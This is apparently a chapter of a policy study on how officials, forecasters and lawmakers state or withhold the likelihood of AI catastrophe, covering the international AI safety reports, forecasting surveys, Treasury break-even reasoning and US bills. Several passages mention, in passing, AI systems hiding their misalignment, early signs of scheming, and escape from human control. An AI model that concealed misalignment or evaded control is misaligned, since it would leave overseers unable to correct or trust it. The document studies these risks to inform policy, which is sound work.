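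The writers finished the January 2025 report on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before it was published, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten all earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that progress might "remain high or even accelerate", and that one of the results had until recently seemed out of reach to many experts, including himself. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written. He did not say how much more likely the results made extremely rapid progress, and added that there was still no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

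### The difficulty of putting numbers on the risk

Both reports define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. By that definition, a report on risk that gives no probabilities is incomplete, and the reports explain why good estimates seemed unavailable.

In the interim report, Bengio's team wrote that the methods for assessing AI risk were "too nascent for good quantitative analysis". There was no agreed method for judging how likely loss of control was or when the necessary capabilities might arrive. They compared AI with nuclear power, where operators have to calculate the chance of serious accidents and keep it below a limit, such as one in a million for a release of radioactivity beyond the plant. They thought the great advantage of this system is that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders can see its decision.

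In the full report, Bengio's team still found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how likely or severe AI harms were. Researchers mostly tested finished models and tried to estimate risk from the results. But a test score doesn't show how people will use a model, and general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to predict them all. Some harms, such as bias and toxic language, are also hard to define. Engineers in other industries work out what could cause an accident, and how often, before they build a system. The report said that AI developers often skipped this step.

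Most of these objections, like the doubts about forecasts that the Government Office for Science raised in 2023, apply more strongly to a precise figure than to a rough verbal estimate given with low confidence. The lack of an agreed method is harder to overcome.

The interim report said that quantitative assessments, even if too uncertain to rely on, might still be "an important complement" in high-stakes decisions because they force people to state their assumptions. The report's conditional judgement on capabilities would have been an obvious place to try this, since a figure for the likelihood of extremely rapid progress would have shown readers what the judgement depended on.

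### The evidence dilemma

The full report is best known for describing the problem this uncertainty creates for governments, which Bengio's team called the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to act before there is much scientific evidence. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

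The writers thought two kinds of arrangement might make the dilemma less severe. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which evidence will trigger which precautions. It might agree, for example, to add defences once a model can substantially help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. This lets people postpone costly measures until there is more reason for them, but it works only if the tests detect the danger in time. In the second, developers have to provide evidence that a new model is safe before they release it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, who may find it as hard to prove safety as regulators do to prove danger.

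The dilemma is particularly sharp for loss of control. The writers argued that if the risk is substantial, people will need to do a lot of technical and regulatory work in advance. Waiting until the risk became clear might not leave enough time, at least if progress was extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hid their misalignment. But they added that policymakers must also consider what preparation costs and that the danger may never materialise.

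The report recommended neither course, because its purpose was to inform policy, not make it. The dilemma as stated doesn't show which mistake is worse. That depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do and how expensive the precautions are, and people still disagree about whether governments can justify acting without knowing the likelihood.

The interim report had come slightly closer to giving advice. In its conclusion, Bengio's team wrote that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" to seek consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone protection against serious harm. As at Bletchley, the team called mainly for study and cooperation.

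### Ireland's objection

The interim report includes a disagreement from only one member of its advisory panel. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder, was concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text did not treat the future of AI as settled. But he thought the language could make humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

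The objection was about tone and its effect on readers, not about any fact or likelihood. It was partly reasonable, because the writers had decided to cover risks and leave out most of the benefits, and a long list of dangers is likely to sound gloomy even if each entry is fair. They had tried to prevent this by writing that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", but that evidently did not satisfy Seoighe. In his second printed comment, he asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and on human rights assessments, which he called a significant omission.

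No panel member recorded an objection to the likelihood wording. This is weak evidence that they all approved of it, because recording a disagreement was optional. They may also have found little to object to in a sentence that allowed for the views that loss of control is implausible, likely or somewhere in between, as the governments at Bletchley had with "there is potential".

Bengio's team seems to have taken some of the criticism into account. They wrote in the full report that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and that "AI does not happen to us", since people's choices determine its future. They also discussed human rights assessments. Seoighe was still on the panel, but the full report has no section for differing views. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described his role as a conduit to AI experts in Ireland, so the earlier objection may not have been his alone.

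### Ministers and the press

The interim report went to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a foreword, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, wrote that concerns ranged from biased algorithms to "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control". He called for a worldwide conversation about these potential risks but did not say how likely they were or mention that researchers disagreed about their likelihood.

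The UK government described the research more dramatically in its press release, saying that it "shows the impact AI could have" if governments and society failed to cooperate more closely on safety. The interim report had listed international coordination as one of several factors that would affect the risks, but had not assessed what would happen without it. The trade press seems to have relied at least partly on the release. Computer Weekly introduced the contributors in a sentence nearly identical to the government's.

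The full report went to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British science secretary, wrote its joint foreword under a heading about taking advantage of AI's opportunities safely. They praised the report as a reference point for decision-makers and noted that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading. They did not mention loss of control or catastrophe. Their argument for safety was that people would not adopt the technology without it, because "safety brings trust!" This argument does not depend on how likely catastrophe is, since ordinary failures and scams would be enough to make people distrust AI.

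Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, took its headline from the sentence "The stakes are high", which Bengio's contributors had used to explain why their work mattered. The headline conveys how much people could lose but not how likely they are to lose it. The article also described the Bletchley Declaration as an agreement by major powers to cooperate on regulating AI, although the Declaration let each country choose its own policies.

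### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, government officials, and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), quoted the sentence about the three groups of experts word for word. It did not add what share of experts belonged to each group or give an estimate of the risk.

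The repetition does not independently confirm that expert opinion was divided in this way, because several people worked on both documents. Bengio helped to plan the Singapore document, as did three senior advisers on the full report, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. Two of the Singapore document's writing coordinators, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, had also worked on the full report, Mindermann as scientific lead.

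Song and colleagues also described the full report as "backed by 33 governments". The advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries and three international organisations, and the report's disclaimer says the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A reader of only the Singapore document could easily think that 33 governments had endorsed the sentence about the three groups.

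However, the Singapore group wrote that the disagreement showed a need for better ways to assess the risk of losing control. They proposed that researchers try to calculate how likely each of the most promising methods for controlling AI is to work. A group at MIT had already outlined how to do this for one method, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The Singapore group also noted that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. If they are right, developers who want fewer restrictions also have a reason to want better estimates.

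## The dispute over leaving out a number

Officials who wanted a likelihood for AI catastrophe had some published estimates to draw on. A forecasting tournament had produced figures by July 2023, three months before the UK papers came out, and a large survey of AI researchers followed in January 2024. But the figures were far apart, and the people who collected them warned against relying on them too heavily. Whether governments should have published their own estimate depends on how reliable such figures are and how a minister could use them.

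### Estimates available by January 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people took part from June to October 2022. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, along with "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers had no practical way to reward correct forecasts of extinction, so they paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

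| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and few people changed their minds after months of argument. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) reports that a quarter of them put the risk at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

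The experts in the tournament may have been more worried about AI than experts in general. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Also, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That might be a reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but the superforecasters' record in the tournament doesn't show that theirs is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and being right about 2025 is weak evidence of being right about 2100.

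In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using three wordings of the question and giving each respondent only one.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
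|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is inconsistent with the first, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. The respondents may have found the danger more believable once the question described how it might happen. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures, so a journalist could honestly report the typical answer as either 5% or 16%.

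Only 15% of the people invited took part. That is normal for a survey of this size, but it could bias the results if worried researchers were keener to answer. Grace and colleagues warned that their respondents were experts in AI but had no special skill at forecasting. They also cited a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues thought that AI researchers might be less suggestible, but had not tested this.

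Despite these faults, the survey showed how many people held each view, which Bengio's team left out of the international reports. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Officials could have published these results as reported opinion, alongside the response rate, without adopting any figure themselves.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer exercises give both much higher and much lower figures, mainly because they define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* consulted 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and policymakers from national governments. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers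 after reading other people's reasoning. Some officials, then, were willing to estimate the likelihood of AI catastrophe when their governments' names were not attached.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The MIT researchers wrote that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

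But in this study a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. An expensive series of cyber attacks could qualify without killing anyone. As a rough check, if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still high enough to suggest that many respondents were thinking of something much milder than mass death.

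The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) set a far stricter threshold. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked them to assume either slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

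| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

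Like the conditional judgement in the January 2025 international report, these forecasts depend on the speed of progress, so they don't give an overall likelihood without a probability for each scenario. For an earlier report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The report's wording implied that their answer, 23%, was the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the report after readers objected in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Because the 23% isn't the probability of the rapid scenario, multiplying it by the 1% in the table would give a meaningless answer.

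### The case for withholding a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, wrote the fullest argument against using such estimates in policy. They start from democratic legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such an explanation unless the forecaster can justify the number. They see three ways a forecaster could try to justify it.

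One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they compare. No past event closely resembles extinction by AI. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

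Another way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

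The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's past success. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. No real track record can therefore show whether someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should have said one in a million.

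They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They fear how ministers would use the numbers, because when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% chance of extinction seems to justify halting AI development, although the 1% may be a guess. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

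Officials could also cite a precedent from the Treasury. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to judging whether a policy is worth its cost, tells departments to test long-lived projects against global warming of 2°C and 4°C. It adds that "it is not possible to assign probabilities" to these scenarios. A department could reasonably argue that the same approach should apply to AI, which scientists understand far less well than climate change.

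An official number might also soon be repeated without its caveats. IDM, a trade publication, reported the 2022 tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as "near 3 per cent". That was the AI experts' median, and the article left out the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government's figure would attract more attention than a research institute's, and ministers would have to defend it.

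### How far the case for withholding goes

Many of these objections count more against a precise figure than a rough one, and they also apply to low estimates. If nobody can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, nobody can reassure the public that the risk is negligible. One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked how they could then be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably increase the danger.

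They had partly anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That political principle is defensible and matters a lot for a ban, but it matters much less for a testing laboratory or a reporting line for accidents, which restrict almost nobody.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. But someone has to state the range before anyone can tell whether a policy suits all of it. A government could follow their advice and still publish "between one in a million and 5% by 2050, with low confidence". They have not avoided numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of AI doom as techno-optimistic, they wrote that 15% was about a thousand times more than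 they would accept under that label, which puts their limit at about 0.015%.

The climate precedent is also weaker than it looks. Officials use climate scenarios to check whether a bridge or a hospital will cope with warming that is already established, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether the catastrophe will happen at all. The pandemic score in the National Risk Register is a precedent for giving a number.

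Another reader of the essay raised a harder problem. An asteroid forecast can leave out human action because the asteroid is coming whether or not anyone tries to deflect it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI forecast has no natural "without precautions" baseline. If officials published a low estimate because they expected strict rules, opponents of the rules could cite it as proof that they were unnecessary. The MIT researchers addressed this by asking for every likelihood twice, once assuming current practices and once assuming moderate precautions. A government could do the same, although its critics would argue about which assumptions were realistic.

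### The case for stating one

The simplest argument for a number is that ministers can't set priorities without one. Money spent on AI safety can't be spent on vaccines or flood defences, so a government that funds one more than another is acting on some view of how likely the disasters are. If it publishes no estimate, Parliament can't examine that view. The Lords committee encountered this problem when it asked for a public AI risk register.

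People can sometimes agree on priorities while disagreeing about likelihood. Participants in the 2022 tournament had to divide a hypothetical extra $10,000, and the time of 100 more researchers, among various threats to humanity. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although the experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely. Priorities also depend on how much others already spend on a problem and how much good more money would do. But every participant had given a figure and could see the others' reasons, so the result doesn't show that they would have agreed if they had known only that AI "could" be catastrophic.

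Vague words also hide disagreement, as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility" did and as "some experts" did in the international reports. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. It also found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

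Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers are not much clearer, because experts turn a vague fear into a percentage that policymakers then interpret as a vague fear. Khan, for example, meant her 15% as reassurance, but it bewildered experts. "Doom" is also vague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use it only for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Officials can fix most of these problems by defining the event, stating the period the estimate covers and comparing 15% with a familiar risk. But if they say only that the event "could" happen, readers won't know how likely it is, however carefully the terms are defined.

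Numbers can also make forecasters accountable. A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI, and that they complement scenarios and other qualitative methods. No one would be left to check a forecast of extinction, but people can check forecasts of earlier events. For example, the 2026 panel gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

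Numbers enter public debate even when governments publish none. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The figures that circulated were 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Axios said there was no scientific way to determine the odds. An official range, published with its reasons, might have given the public something to compare these figures with, or it might equally have become one more alarming number on social media.

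### Does a possibility prove too much?

Philosophers say an argument "proves too much" if the same reasoning would also establish something absurd. The argument "this could kill everyone, nobody can rule it out, so the government must act" seems to have this fault. Nobody can rule out an alien invasion either, but governments don't build defences against one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention aliens at the start of their essay to show that governments have to prioritise. A government that prepared for every conceivable disaster would run out of money.

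Loss of control over AI is more than a mere possibility because, unlike an alien invasion, it has a known mechanism and warning signs. By January 2025, Bengio's team had reported that unintended goals can arise in training and that there were early signs of an ability to scheme. There is no comparable evidence for an invasion, since nobody has detected an alien spacecraft or even a microbe beyond Earth.

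People can also use warning signs to find out that a worry is mistaken, and a worry that no observation could weaken deserves less public money. The worry about catastrophic risk from AI would have become less serious if AI systems had stopped improving in 2023, or if more capable models had turned out to be easier to supervise in every respect.

The reply has limits. Some evidence supports the early steps of the mechanism, but the later ones, in which an uncontrolled system overcomes all efforts to stop it, are mostly speculation. Angela McLean had made much the same complaint to the Lords committee. Smaller disasters may also serve as warnings that make the worst outcome less likely, and some of the 2026 panel expected them to provoke protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is, which may be what happened when Grace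 and colleagues mentioned loss of control in their question.

A mechanism is a reason to investigate and prepare, but a minister can't tell from it whether the chance is 5% or one in a million. Adding a number doesn't make an unexplained possibility more credible. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would believe it without evidence. A government that published a likelihood for AI catastrophe would also have to publish the mechanism and the warning signs, which would probably be more useful to Parliament than the figure.

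### A break-even calculation

A government can also start with the cost of a policy and calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the policy to be worthwhile. HM Treasury calls the result a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption makes a proposal stop being good value, and requires officials to calculate such values for their preferred option. A doctoral researcher quoted in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus similarly argued that a probability of doom matters only in relation to particular decisions, so the first step is to find the threshold at which a decision would change.

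Suppose a safety programme costs £100 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe in that year. It is worth its cost if half of the yearly chance, multiplied by the harm, comes to more than £100 million. In general:

break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × harm)

To put a value on the harm, officials need a figure for each death. The round figure of £2 million is a little out of date. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for a road death, at 2023 prices despite its title. The current figure is probably higher, because the government uses a common value and raises it each year with inflation and real incomes, according to a Treasury answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*.

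The Lords committee considered a catastrophe that causes 1,000 deaths and £10 billion in damage. At £2 million a death, the harm is £12 billion, and the programme is worth its cost if the yearly chance is above about 1.7%. The newer value raises the harm to £12.4 billion and lowers the threshold to 1.6%. If the catastrophe instead kills 67 million people, roughly the population of the UK, the threshold is about 1.5 in a million at £2 million a death and 1.2 in a million at the newer value. Updating the value of a death therefore lowers the threshold by less than a fifth, while switching to the larger catastrophe lowers it by a factor of about 13,000 at the newer value.

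| Catastrophe | Harm | Break-even if the programme removes 50% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths and £10 billion in damage | £12.4 billion | 1.6% | 8.1% | 81% |
| 6.7 million deaths | £16 trillion | 12 in a million | 62 in a million | 620 in a million |
| 67 million deaths | £162 trillion | 1.2 in a million | 6.2 in a million | 62 in a million |

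Two ministers could therefore disagree about the programme only because one pictures a failed payment system and the other pictures extinction. The 2026 panel's smaller disaster could involve only 50 deaths and little other damage, or about £120 million of harm. Halving the risk would then be worth at most £60 million even if such a disaster were certain every year, so the programme would never be worth its cost. An official document that calls a harm "catastrophic" without giving a threshold is therefore of little help with spending decisions.

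The bottom row also takes the Treasury's method beyond its intended use. HM Treasury says its figure is "not the value of a life" but the value of a small change in the risk of death, such as a safer road junction provides. £162 trillion is more than fifty times what the UK produces in a year, so people could not pay that much to prevent anything. But the row excludes deaths abroad and the loss of all future generations, which some people would count as most of the harm.

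The assumption that the programme would halve the risk is as open to doubt as the probability. Nobody has shown that £100 million a year would remove half of the danger from AI, and a British programme would have limited influence over models that companies build in America or China. The Treasury tells officials to correct for optimism because the benefits of public projects are usually lower than forecast. If the programme removed only 1% of the risk, the smaller catastrophe would need a yearly chance of 81% to justify the programme, and if it removed none, no probability would be high enough. A badly designed programme could also increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would.

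Whether the missing number matters depends on how much of the risk a programme would remove. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 49 in a million a year, and the AI experts' 3% to about 390 in a million. On the extinction row, a £100 million programme that halved the risk would be justified if the annual risk were above 1.2 in a million. Both estimates are far above that, so both groups should support the programme, and a government could justify it without deciding who was right. If the programme removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would be 62 in a million, which is just above the superforecasters' estimate but well below the AI experts'.

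A programme that halves the risk of extinction but costs £10 billion a year breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 124 in a million, or one in 8,000. The experts' estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. A government proposing such a programme could decline to give a precise probability, but it would have to tell the public whether it thought the risk was above or below one in 8,000, and why.

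## How lawmakers in the United States and the European Union used the possibility of catastrophe, 2023–2025

Unlike a summit declaration, which can simply call a catastrophe possible, a law has to tell companies or officials what to do about it, and a court may later have to decide whether they did it. Lawmakers in Washington, California, New York and Brussels therefore needed wording for how severe and how likely a harm had to be. The states set fairly exact thresholds for severity, in casualties and dollars. For likelihood, lawmakers mostly used words such as "unreasonable" and "foreseeable" rather than percentages. Congress once ordered officials to report how likely global catastrophes were, but the researchers who did the work gave no figure of their own for AI. In Europe, companies that sign a voluntary code now have to estimate the probability themselves.

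### A statute that required likelihoods

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022, almost a year before the Bletchley summit, and is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A later definition by British government scientists also included societal collapse. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither of the Act's definitions specifies a number of deaths. They don't name AI, but they cover threats from "emerging technologies".

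The act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security one year to report to Congress, with another report due every ten years. Each report must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, "including separate estimates for the likelihood of occurrence and potential consequences". For individual threats, the secretary has to give such estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". This exception makes the total hard to estimate, because doing so requires some view of the largest threats.

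The department commissioned an assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six threats. Its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, so even a firm estimate of likelihood would not have been official.

| Threat | Likelihood in the RAND assessment |
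|---|---|
| Supervolcano | one very large eruption about every 15,000 years |
| Asteroid or comet that devastates the whole world | one about every 10 million years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | other people's estimates, from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | no figure |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "deeply uncertain" |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here for situations in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to give its uncertain parts, or how to value the outcomes.

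Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. Evidence is sparse for risks that are new, rare or poorly understood, so they would have had low confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. The six threats also arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The second reason explains why probabilities weren't the main product, but not why the summary gives a likelihood for supervolcanoes and none for AI.

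Lawmakers described how each disaster might unfold and where people could interrupt it. For example, an AI model might suggest a new toxic molecule, but somebody would still have to make it in a laboratory. Officials can use this to decide where to add a safeguard without knowing the overall probability of disaster, but they would need that probability to decide how much to spend on it.

The RAND researchers were less agnostic about AI takeover than the summary suggests. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". A year earlier, the UK Government Office for Science had found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. Both findings can be true if there is little evidence of any kind. But the British wording leads a reader to take the danger seriously until someone disproves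 it, rather than set it aside until someone demonstrates it, as RAND's does.

The RAND sentence has weak support. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the emergent abilities of language models are a mirage. Neither subject settles what AI might do by 2054. Willis and colleagues themselves warned that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability".

Willis and colleagues also reported other people's estimates. In three surveys, the median AI researcher gave a 2% or 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run. In another study, 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, which is close to what Congress had asked for, an expert estimate covering about 30 years. The participants were apparently the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the passage omits the superforecasters, who were less worried.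 Willis and colleagues adopted none of these estimates and took them as a sign that more research was needed.

They did make one judgement of likelihood, writing that AI was about as likely to be the means of a global environmental catastrophe as people were to cause one anyway, "which seems high as it is". Since they could make this rough comparison, they could perhaps have made one for other routes to catastrophe.

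### The Senate forum and the Romney framework

On 6 December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the goal was to consider "what guardrails, if any" were needed, not to cause panic. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, lists Yoshua Bengio and a partner in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the speakers.

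Some guests disagreed about how likely catastrophe was. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI, a much stronger claim than that they might. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation advised senators to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims" (Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*). Schumer told reporters that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

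In his closing statement, Schumer listed points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that research on alignment "is key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems" (Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). His wording assumes that some risk exists but doesn't indicate how large it is. As at Bletchley, the participants could support research without agreeing on the size of the risk. Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

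In April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, made a more specific proposal. In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024), they proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models "to safeguard against four extreme risks", namely the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They based their case on the possibility that, "in a worst-case scenario", terrorists or hostile states "could one day" use such models to cause widespread harm.

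The senators' framework would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations that was either general-purpose or meant for work in a dangerous field such as bioengineering. It set no minimum likelihood or severity of harm. Developers would have to notify a federal body before training and obtain a licence before release. Officials would license "low risk" models for open release and restrict riskier ones to vetted customers, but the framework doesn't explain how they would sort models by risk.

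The letter also cites the British discussion paper of October 2023, quoting its judgement that frontier AI "will almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. That judgement is about what attackers can do, not whether they will kill anyone, and the senators left out the paper's long discussion of losing control of AI. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) objected to this narrow scope, because well-meaning people might also be unable to control an advanced system. The omission probably made the proposal easier to defend, because the senators could cite defence, intelligence and energy officials on weapons, and Congress already regulates dangerous materials. However, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, Romney described the risks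 more broadly, as risks to national security "and our humanity at large".

The senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, the bill would have given a new office 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with "a presumption of approval". Under that presumption, officials who couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous would have had to approve it. The evidence on catastrophic risk was so thin that this rule might have decided many of the difficult cases. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

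### A bill to measure the likelihood

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models to gather the missing data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each one. It would also help Congress determine whether AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.

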